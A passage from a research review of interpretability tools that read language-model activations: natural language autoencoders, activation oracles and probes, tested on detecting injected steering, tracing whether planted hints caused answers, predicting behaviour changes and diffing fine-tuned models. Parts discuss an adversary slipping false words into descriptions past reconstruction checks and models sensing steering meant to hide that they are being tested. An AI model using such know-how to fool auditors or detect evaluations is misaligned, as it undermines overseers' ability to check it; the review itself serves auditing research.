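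So only the average of the activations that fit a description matters. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the remaining two, right and left, average to zero. The lowest possible error is therefore 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

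Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

The vector $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the activation remains. If the activation points right, the noisy copy may be about equally close to right and up. The word "horizontal" then rules out up, which makes the noise easier to remove. The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels, and in this example it is higher for "horizontal" than for an uninformative description by about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

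The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained. Unsupported claims include those the source text contradicts. The last two columns show how often a judge given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Continuation found, standard | Continuation found, Flow-NLA |
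|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects on all three models. This is a real improvement with little downside, though Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the setups may explain part of it. But most claims in the descriptions are still unsupported, and Denamganaï's example also applies here. If the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" and the reconstructor undid the swap before removing the noise, the training reward would be the same.

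### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to improve the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that affect the reconstruction. The training metric rose, but a separate check found no increase in such claims. The verbalizer had mostly learned to restructure its sentences.

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the target model. Small linear predictors, or heads, learn to read chosen facts from its activations while the model itself is training. Both the model and the heads are trained to minimise

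$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second, weighted by $w$, penalises activations from which the heads can't decode the chosen facts. Because the heads and the model could learn an encoding that other probes can't decode, Dingeto measured the results with new probes fitted after training.

In the template setting, the new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and text prediction worsened by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs for these models produced descriptions with the correct facts almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

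The results were weaker for Pythia 160M, a small model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected whether a word had appeared recently with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Of the context words that a new verbalizer stated, 44% to 46% were correct, compared with about 6% without RECAP. So the activations held the information reliably, but the verbalizer passed on only part of it. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

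An auditor may do better to check a description with a probe than to trust its reconstruction score. Dingeto simulated an adversary who inserts a false word into an honest description, choosing the word that lowers the score least. This choice removed about 87% of the usual drop in score. A probe still distinguished false words from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

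This protection covers only the chosen words; for other words, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. The protection also has to be trained into the target model, and it fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning without the heads. Even with the protection in place, the probe confirms only that the activation contains a fact, and changing these activations in Pythia barely affected the model's behaviour. Developers would also have to decide in advance which facts to keep readable, which they can't do for a plan or suspicion that nobody has thought of.

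## Can a reader tell that an activation was altered?

If a description of an activation mentions bread, that alone doesn't show whether the text was about bread or a researcher added a steering vector for bread. An investigator might want to know whether anyone changed the activation, and if so, also at which layer and how strongly. Most experiments with activation oracles and NLAs test only whether the reader can name the concept.

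Whether models themselves can detect such changes also matters for audits. Researchers sometimes steer a model away from suspecting that it is being tested, then check whether it behaves worse. If the model could detect the steering, it would have a new reason to suspect a test.

### Finding the added concept

Bazzani and Mossing built steering vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages. They added these vectors at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, at every position, while the model processed 48 web documents. In the main test, the added vector was as long as a typical layer-12 activation. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to such an activation would turn the activation by 45 degrees, a large change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the NLA's description was noticeably about the concept.

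The baseline NLA had trained only on layer 24, but it mentioned the concept more reliably when it received activations from layer 12 or 18. This may be because twelve more layers have added their own output by layer 24, so the concept makes up less of the activation. The short final training stage that rewards true claims made these mentions less common.

The judge didn't check whether the description mentioned outside interference, so a description that wrongly presents the document as an article about bread would get full credit. The score also doesn't subtract the rate at which descriptions would mention the concept without steering. The NLA did better at some layers than others, but its descriptions didn't indicate where the researchers had added the vector.

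*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* comes closer to testing whether a reader can detect steering. It reports that oracles can detect subtle steering before it shows in the text. The researchers steered a model towards a pirate concept at strengths from 0 to 1. At each strength, they asked the oracle five questions, including "Is the model behaving strangely?" and "What is the model thinking about?"

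At a steering strength of 0.15, the output was nearly identical to the unsteered output. A language model that read only the output found no change, but the oracle detected the shift. By 0.5, the output had changed completely. At 1.0, the model wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle returned empty answers.

This is decent evidence that an oracle can detect an added concept that the output doesn't reveal, but weaker evidence that it can detect interference. The test used only one concept, and an oracle that detects a pirate concept in an activation might call the model's behaviour strange for that reason alone. Testing the oracle on an unsteered model reading a pirate story would be a useful control. Also, none of the three training tasks that Karvonen and colleagues used teaches the oracle to tell altered activations from normal ones.

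### No prompt produces a steered activation

In principle, there is a difference for a reader to detect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so only finitely many prompts exist. They produce finitely many activations at any given layer, and almost all possible vectors match none of these.

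Suppose activations had just one entry, and prompts could produce only the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Adding 0.2 gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, none of which a prompt can produce. Adding 0.3 would turn 0.1 into 0.4, but a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0.3.

Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a prompt's activation and a steered one, as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

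$$g(\Theta) = \|h_{\text{prompt}}(\Theta) - (h_{\text{run}}(\Theta) + v(\Theta))\|^2$$

Here $h_{\text{run}}$ is the activation in the steered run just before the vector $v$ is added at that position. If the model's nonlinear functions are smooth enough, $g$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which $g$ isn't zero. The result also holds after ordinary training, because earlier work showed that training preserves the property the proof relies on.

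They also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three open models. An algorithm that can recover the prompt from a normal activation found no such prompt for the steered ones. Prompts with many examples didn't produce matching activations either.

However, the theorem only rules out an exact match. Even a change of one part in a billion would count, and no reader could be expected to detect it. In practice, what matters is how large the change is compared with the normal variation between activations. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a formula for this under the simplifying assumption that the variation is Gaussian:

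$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering vector $v$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of normal activations. If $v$ has length 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the SNR is 0.5 along a direction where normal activations have a standard deviation of 2, and 10 along one where the standard deviation is 0.1. So the same amount of steering can be hard to detect in one direction and obvious in another.

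Some changes can't be detected from a single vector. In activation patching, a researcher might replace the vector at "Italy" with the one that "France" had in another prompt. A reader that receives only this vector can't detect the swap, because a real prompt produced it. Mishra and colleagues prove that even if someone chooses a steering vector that makes the activation at one position match one from a real prompt, the match almost surely fails at the next position. Readers that take activations from several positions might therefore have a better chance of detecting a change.

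An investigator who has the text and the original model can detect steering without a reader, by running the model again unsteered and subtracting the activations. Apart from rounding errors, the first layer where the activations differ is where someone added the vector, and the difference at that layer is the vector. A reader would be useful mainly when no unsteered run is available.

### What rescaling removes

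Activation oracles (Karvonen et al.) and NLAs (Fraser-Taliente et al.) lose some of this evidence because they rescale activations before reading them, which removes the original length. Suppose steering adds a vector of length $r$ at right angles to an activation of length 1. The result has length $\sqrt{1 + r^2}$ and points $\arctan r$ away from the original direction.

| Length of the added vector | Length of the result | Change in direction |
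|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 27° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 45° |
| 4 | 4.12 | 76° |
| 8 | 8.06 | 83° |

Raising the steering strength from 4 to 8 nearly doubles the length of the result but turns it by only another 7 degrees. After rescaling, the reader receives nearly the same input in both cases, so the two strengths would be hard to distinguish. If the added vector points the same way as the activation, the direction doesn't change, and the reader receives exactly the same input as it would without steering. This is an inference from how the readers take in activations, and none of these papers tests it.

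Rescaling mainly removes unusual length as a warning sign. The activation's direction can still be evidence that it was altered. Finitely many prompts can produce only finitely many directions, so a steered activation will usually point in a direction that no prompt produces. One version of the oracle for Qwen3-8B adds activations at their original length, so it could use length too.

### Asking the steered model

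A steered model processes the altered activations at their full magnitude and can compare them with activations at other positions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models can report such changes. Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into a model's activations and asked whether it detected one. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words.

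At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models reported none in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. With random vectors, even at four times the strength, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

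The explanation in the prompt helped. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the same concept before that reply, the model more often claimed the word was intentional, so it sometimes treated an injected concept as its own plan.

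In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the steering vector before asking about it. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could therefore detect the vector only from traces it had left in the stored results from an earlier turn. The table shows the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether someone had injected a concept.

| What the prompt included | No injection | Injection |
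|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document on how models might access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

Filler text of the same length had little effect on answers to this question, so the content of the document mattered. But the document doesn't help every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A model's denial is weak evidence that nobody steered it, because another prompt might have produced a different answer.

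The logit lens, a simple reader, showed a larger difference between steered and unsteered runs than the model's answers did. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and shrank before the output. This is probably the best evidence that a reader can help detect an intervention. But the lens was reading the model's developing answer to a direct question, so the result doesn't show that a reader could find the same evidence in an ordinary conversation.

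The experiment also included prompts that wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning. These worked about as well as accurate ones, so the model seems unable to identify what kind of change the researchers made. No published experiment appears to test whether a model or a reader can name the layer or strength of an injection.

### Detecting a change without naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. In the NLA steering test, by contrast, a description could name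 the concept without mentioning an injection.

The controls also give reasons for doubt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this wasn't a problem, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so it probably does detect some injections, but the raw rate overstates how many.

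*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the view that detecting an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. In Gemma 3 27B, detection depends on MLPs about 70% of the way through the model, while naming relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers. Some features respond to changes in many directions and suppress other features that would lead the model to answer "No". The version of Gemma without chat training answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, so the ability to detect injections seems to come from later training. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

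A mechanism like this is unlikely to help an oracle much. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an oracle is itself a steered model, because it works by adding outside vectors to its own activations. A mechanism that detects only the presence of an added vector should therefore respond to every activation the oracle reads, including unaltered ones.

Training can make models much better at detecting steering. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on examples with and without injected concepts. On 121 new concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. It named 71.2% of the concepts and had no false alarms on clean inputs.

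But the training taught the models to recognise a certain kind of vector. The researchers also tested one of them, Gemma 2 9B, on steering vectors built with other methods. It detected 64% to 96% of them when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3. Such a detector could miss an intervention made with an unfamiliar method.

### Holding the concept fixed

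To show that a reader can detect an injection, researchers would have to compare how it reads a concept that comes from a prompt with how it reads the same concept injected at the same strength. No published experiment appears to do this, but two come close.

In one of Lindsey's tests, he gave models a sentence and injected a vector for another word into their activations at the same tokens. All the models could repeat the sentence and report the injected word well above chance. But the word was unrelated to the sentence, so the models could tell the two apart by content.

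Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." When they did this without an injection, neither of their models ever reported an injection, so the word alone didn't cause false alarms. However, a single word probably leaves a much weaker trace of the concept in later activations than a steering vector does, so the models might be responding to how strong the concept is, wherever it comes from.

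A matched test would control for this. Each run could end with the same neutral sentence, such as "The library closes at six on Fridays," and the reader would receive activations only from that sentence. Before it would come a passage about furniture, which mentions bread in one condition but not in the others. To set the strength of the injection, the researchers would measure how far each activation extends along the bread vector $v$, which has length 1:

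$$\alpha = v \cdot (h_{\text{bread text}} - h_{\text{plain text}})$$

If the score is 5 after the passage that mentions bread and 2 after the plain one, they would add 3 times the vector:

| Condition | Passage before the sentence | Added vector | Bread score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Furniture, with mentions of bread | None | 5 |
| Injection | Furniture only | $3v$ | 5 |
| Neutral | Furniture only | None | 2 |

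The reader would have to tell the first two conditions apart. Bread is about equally out of place in both, so finding an odd combination of topics wouldn't be enough. The oracle could answer whether the concept came from the text or from outside, and a judge could try to guess the condition from an NLA's descriptions. Because the oracles are biased towards "No", AUROC would be a better measure than accuracy.

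The researchers should also train a linear probe to separate the two conditions, then test it on new concepts and on vectors built with other methods. For a fair comparison, one version of the oracle should train on the same labelled examples. Running the probe on both original and rescaled activations would help explain a reader's failure. If the probe succeeded only on the original activations, rescaling probably removed the useful evidence. If it succeeded on both, the evidence reached the reader, but the reader failed to report it. If neither the probe nor the reader succeeded, the trace might be too weak, or in a form neither can decode.

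## Can a reader tell where information came from?

Even when nobody has altered an activation, its content can come from several places. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "D", and a description of the activation just before the answer mentions D. The prompt may have contained a professor's opinion that the answer is D, the model may have known the answer from its original training, or someone may have fine-tuned it to favour D. An investigator could ask three questions about this:

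| Question | How to check without a reader |
|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt supplied the content? | Edit one part at a time |
| Did it come from the prompt, the original weights or fine-tuning? | Change the prompt, and run the original model on the same prompt |
| Did it cause the answer? | Remove the source and see whether the answer changes |

The last question is separate from the other two, because the professor's opinion may have put D into the activation even though the model would have chosen D anyway.

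### Why an activation may not record its sources

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a sum doesn't record its parts. Let $d$ be a direction that represents "the answer is D". Leaving out the token's embedding, the activation's component along $d$ is

$$h_\ell \cdot d = (\text{added by attention}) + (\text{added by MLPs})$$

Suppose attention copies D from the professor's opinion and adds 3 to this component, while the MLPs add 0. The total is 3. It is also 3 if the MLPs recall D from the weights and add 3, while attention adds 0. A reader can't tell from this component alone whether the model copied D or recalled it.

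Real activations have thousands of other entries, and copying from the professor's opinion will probably leave traces of the professor too. A reader could use these traces to guess the source. But the same traces might be there if the model had processed the opinion without using it.

Causes are even harder to read from one activation. Denamganaï points out that a single activation doesn't determine what the model computes next, because the next layer also uses information from earlier positions. The professor's opinion could therefore affect the answer without passing through the activation that the reader receives.

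The source may still be recoverable in principle. Mishra and colleagues' algorithm can reconstruct the prompt from the activation, and someone could then delete the opinion from the prompt and run the model again. But the evidence would then come from the second run, which anyone with the transcript and the model can do without a reader.

### Did the hint cause the answer?

To score a reader on questions about causes, researchers need cases where they know the cause. They plant a hint in the prompt, for example by marking one of the answers, and record the model's reply. Then they run the prompt again without the hint to see whether the answer changes. The reader receives only an activation from the first run.

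Denamganaï tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B in this way, requiring them to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The hints were of four kinds: a professor's opinion, metadata listing the answer, a supposedly hidden grading function, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The table shows one example, where the correct answer was A.

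| Prompt | Qwen's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | B | (for comparison) |
| The professor suggests D | D | The hint caused the answer |
| The professor suggests B | B | The answer is the model's own |

The two transcripts with hints look alike, since each contains a hint and a reply that agrees with it. Only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer. But the labels miss one kind of influence. In the last row, Qwen may have copied B from the professor without using its own knowledge, and the label would be the same because Qwen would have answered B without the hint.

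A monitor could also score well by predicting that the hint changed the answer whenever the answer is wrong. This works because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others often pointed to the right one. The shortcut gives an AUROC of 0.82 on MMLU without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option, weighted so that the shortcut does no better than chance.

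A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on WMDP. On the MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint, where the shortcut fails, the probe scored 0.84, though there were only 14 such questions. On Gemma, it scored 0.87 on MMLU and 0.76 on WMDP. So the activations contained evidence of whether the hint had caused the answer.

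Very little of this evidence appeared in the text. The next table shows how well different monitors for Qwen could pick the true account of what caused the answer over the false one. As in the lineup experiment, a gain of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect score.

| Monitor | Evidence | All hints wrong | Model also wrong without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | Transcript | 17.1% | 20.7% |
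| Language model judge | NLA description | −0.3% | 6.0% |
| Small text-entailment model | NLA description | 7.0% | 8.1% |
| The NLA's reconstructor | NLA description | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| The NLA's reconstructor | Activation | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Several of these gains, including the 20.7%, are within the noise. The judge with the transcript may have done better by estimating how tempting each hint was. It gained only 4% on Gemma when all the hints were wrong.

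None of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. Monitors using them also couldn't identify which of the four kinds of hint the prompt contained, though this is a much easier question about the source. The judge with the transcript gained 99% on that question, but no monitor using Qwen's descriptions or activations gained more than 2%. No monitor using text from the logit lens or an activation oracle gained more than 5% on any of these tests.

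The comparison unfairly favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction, while the NLA had to mention it unprompted. The oracle again received only a generic request, and it read a layer it had not been trained on. It might do better if asked directly whether the model had followed the hint.

It's also unclear what the probe detects. The model may be more confident when the hint agrees with its own choice, and some trace of the rejected answer may remain when the hint overrides that choice. A probe could rely on either sign even if nothing in the activation represents the hint as the cause. An auditor could still use such a probe, but a reader would have to infer the cause from the same indirect signs.

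### Looking in the right place

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with NLAs. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 MMLU questions in one prompt. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then read an NLA's description of the activation at that square and had to decide whether the square had influenced Qwen's answer.

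In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar prompts but asked whether the squares marked correct answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing ask about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor extra layers and positions made much difference on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case their NLAs may already capture all of it.

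Denamganaï's probe results seem to contradict this, but they depend heavily on the position of the activation. The table shows the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B at five of the nine positions tested.

| Position of the activation | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| End of the hint | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| End of the answer options | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| End of the user's message | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Last token before the answer letter | 0.73 | 0.72 |
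| The answer letter | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In these prompts the hint comes before the question, so the activation at the end of the hint can't reflect how the model will respond to that question. But even after the model had read all the options, the probe was no better than chance. It did best just before the answer. Denamganaï chose that position as the best of nine using Qwen alone, which probably inflates the Qwen scores somewhat, but the probe did even better on Gemma at the same position.

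Bazzani and Mossing read the activation at the square, before the model had to answer or had read any options that followed. The information may therefore have been absent there but present a few tokens later. This is only a possible explanation, since the two experiments used different models and prompts. Fitting a probe at each position in Bazzani and Mossing's test would help settle it.

Applying an NLA at a better position may not be enough, though. Denamganaï found that descriptions at the end of the hint repeated its content whether or not the hint later changed the answer. Descriptions just before the answer, where the probe worked best, did not mention the hint.

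### Would this edit change the behaviour?

A planted hint is a narrow test, because the researchers choose the cue in advance and look for one particular effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. Their automated method, CHIVE, mostly uses real conversations between users and chatbots, and has four steps:

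1. Sample 30 replies from the target model for each prompt.
2. Have another model flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in several ways, sampling new replies each time to measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds it down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names seem to have misled the model.

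The researchers write up to four claims from each investigation, each stating that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop the cases in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits the agent chose to try. The researchers also exclude claims with vague mechanisms, edits that change several things at once, and results they can't reproduce.

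A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then receives the transcript and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can call a tool that reads the target's activations, up to five times. For Gemma, there were 1,294 claims. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
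| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse at predicting. The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B was the target, and changing the number of tool calls or token positions made no clear difference. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, but it didn't succeed.

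The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. The descriptions that the predictor requested explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%) of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Checking the descriptions at every token raised this only to 1.2%.

Weaker clues were more common. A judge found some support for the suspected cause in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these clues to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they seem mostly to repeat information already in the transcript.

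Two examples from earlier runs show why descriptions both help and mislead. In one, Gemma gave a wrong explanation of code that a decompiler had produced. The descriptions of Gemma's activations didn't mention decompilers but repeatedly mentioned preventing compiler optimisation. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised this explanation and would give it even without the surrounding code.

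In the other example, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly attributed the name to Gemma's training. Without the descriptions, the predictor had favoured the right answer. The source is especially hard to identify when a name the model learned in training also appears in the prompt, because the name's associations are similar whichever source the model used.

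CHIVE is a substantial negative result, but it only covers behaviour whose cause can be found by editing the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see its effect instead of predicting it. Activation readers matter more for questions that are hard to test this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader would do on CHIVE, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model. CHIVE also excluded steering and activation patching, because these would come close to running the experiment.

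Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to some earlier investigations. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had studied, without the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty training data among its first three guesses every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 6 times out of 10. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an NLA may often be more useful for choosing between explanations than for thinking of them. Choosing is the harder task, and CHIVE tests a form of it.

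### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 claims each to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Each model answers from its own transcript, so no reader is involved.

Both models improved a lot on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one test, users gave their opinion before asking whether someone had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. On MMLU questions with hints, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still predicted a change far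 too often.

The trained models probably didn't learn to inspect themselves. On CHIVE's claims, they scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. The researchers also trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This suggests they learned which edits tend to matter for a particular model, as an outsider could.

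Using the same pair of models, Li, Guo and colleagues had found a large advantage for self-prediction on hints. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs, but suggest that the advantage may need more training to appear on more varied tasks.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their specific claims were often wrong.

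### Subtracting the original model

It is easier to tell what came from fine-tuning if the original model is available. An investigator can run both models on the same prompt and subtract their activations at the same layer and position:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Suppose one entry of an activation represents a joke in the prompt and another represents financial advice. If the original model's activation is $(5, 0)$ and the fine-tuned model's is $(5, 1)$, the difference is $(0, 1)$. The joke cancels out, and what remains must be due to fine-tuning. In practice the prompt won't cancel completely, because fine-tuning can also change how a model processes it.

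Karvonen and colleagues tried this with an activation oracle on six models, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. They asked each fine-tuned model and its original for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then gave the oracle the differences between the two models' activations at the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle had never trained on such differences, but its answers could still point to the subject of the fine-tuning.

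An agent had to work out what the fine-tuning had been about from ten of the oracle's answers. In some runs it could also talk to both models. It scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with a specialised method that combines Patchscopes and steering, and slightly better than with conversation alone. A score of 2 means roughly identifying the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad.

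Karvonen and colleagues argue that a score of 2 may be close to the maximum, because only one of the six models often gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This isn't entirely convincing, because the models still gave bad advice on the subject they were trained on, and the scoring rules award 4 points for identifying the subject and noticing that something about it is unsafe. The oracle helped the agent find what had changed, but there is little evidence that it revealed why the change was dangerous.

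*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applies the same idea to NLAs. An NLA trains on whole activations, so it's not obvious that it can describe the result of a subtraction. The researchers tested this with word analogies, such as subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions across four models named the expected word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word. In cases where the second added word (here "woman") never led to the expected word on its own, the full combination did 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizer might have solved some analogies from the two added words, but the subtraction clearly affected the text.

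The researchers then subtracted each original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions. The NLAs' descriptions of these differences contained the secret word for most Taboo versions. More reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including on Taboo models left out of that training.

The most informative positions came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting tokens around it. The activations there don't depend on the user's message, and the fine-tuned model doesn't have to write anything, so the secret word can't have come from the message or a reply. The original model also received the same earlier text. This is good evidence that the word came from fine-tuning.

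Both kinds of reader rescale what they receive, so their text doesn't show how large a difference is. A separate measure, activation shift, does:

$$\mathrm{ActShift} = \frac{\text{squared distance between the two models' activations}}{\text{variance between neutral prompts in the original model}}$$

The measure uses activations rescaled to a common length. It is 0 if fine-tuning left the activation unchanged and 1 if fine-tuning moved it about as far as a typical change of prompt would. An investigator could use it to check whether a striking description comes from a tiny difference.

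The NLAs did less well on models fine-tuned on bad advice. They beat a baseline that could only talk to the models, but did not beat the best methods for comparing models. The Taboo models are also an easy case, because each has one secret, and a word that appears nowhere in the prompt stands out. CHIVE's behaviours are harder partly because their causes are often ordinary parts of the prompt. Subtraction can't separate information that came from the prompt from information that came from the original weights, because the two models share both. It also can't show that the fine-tuned content caused a particular reply, which would require removing the content and running the model again.
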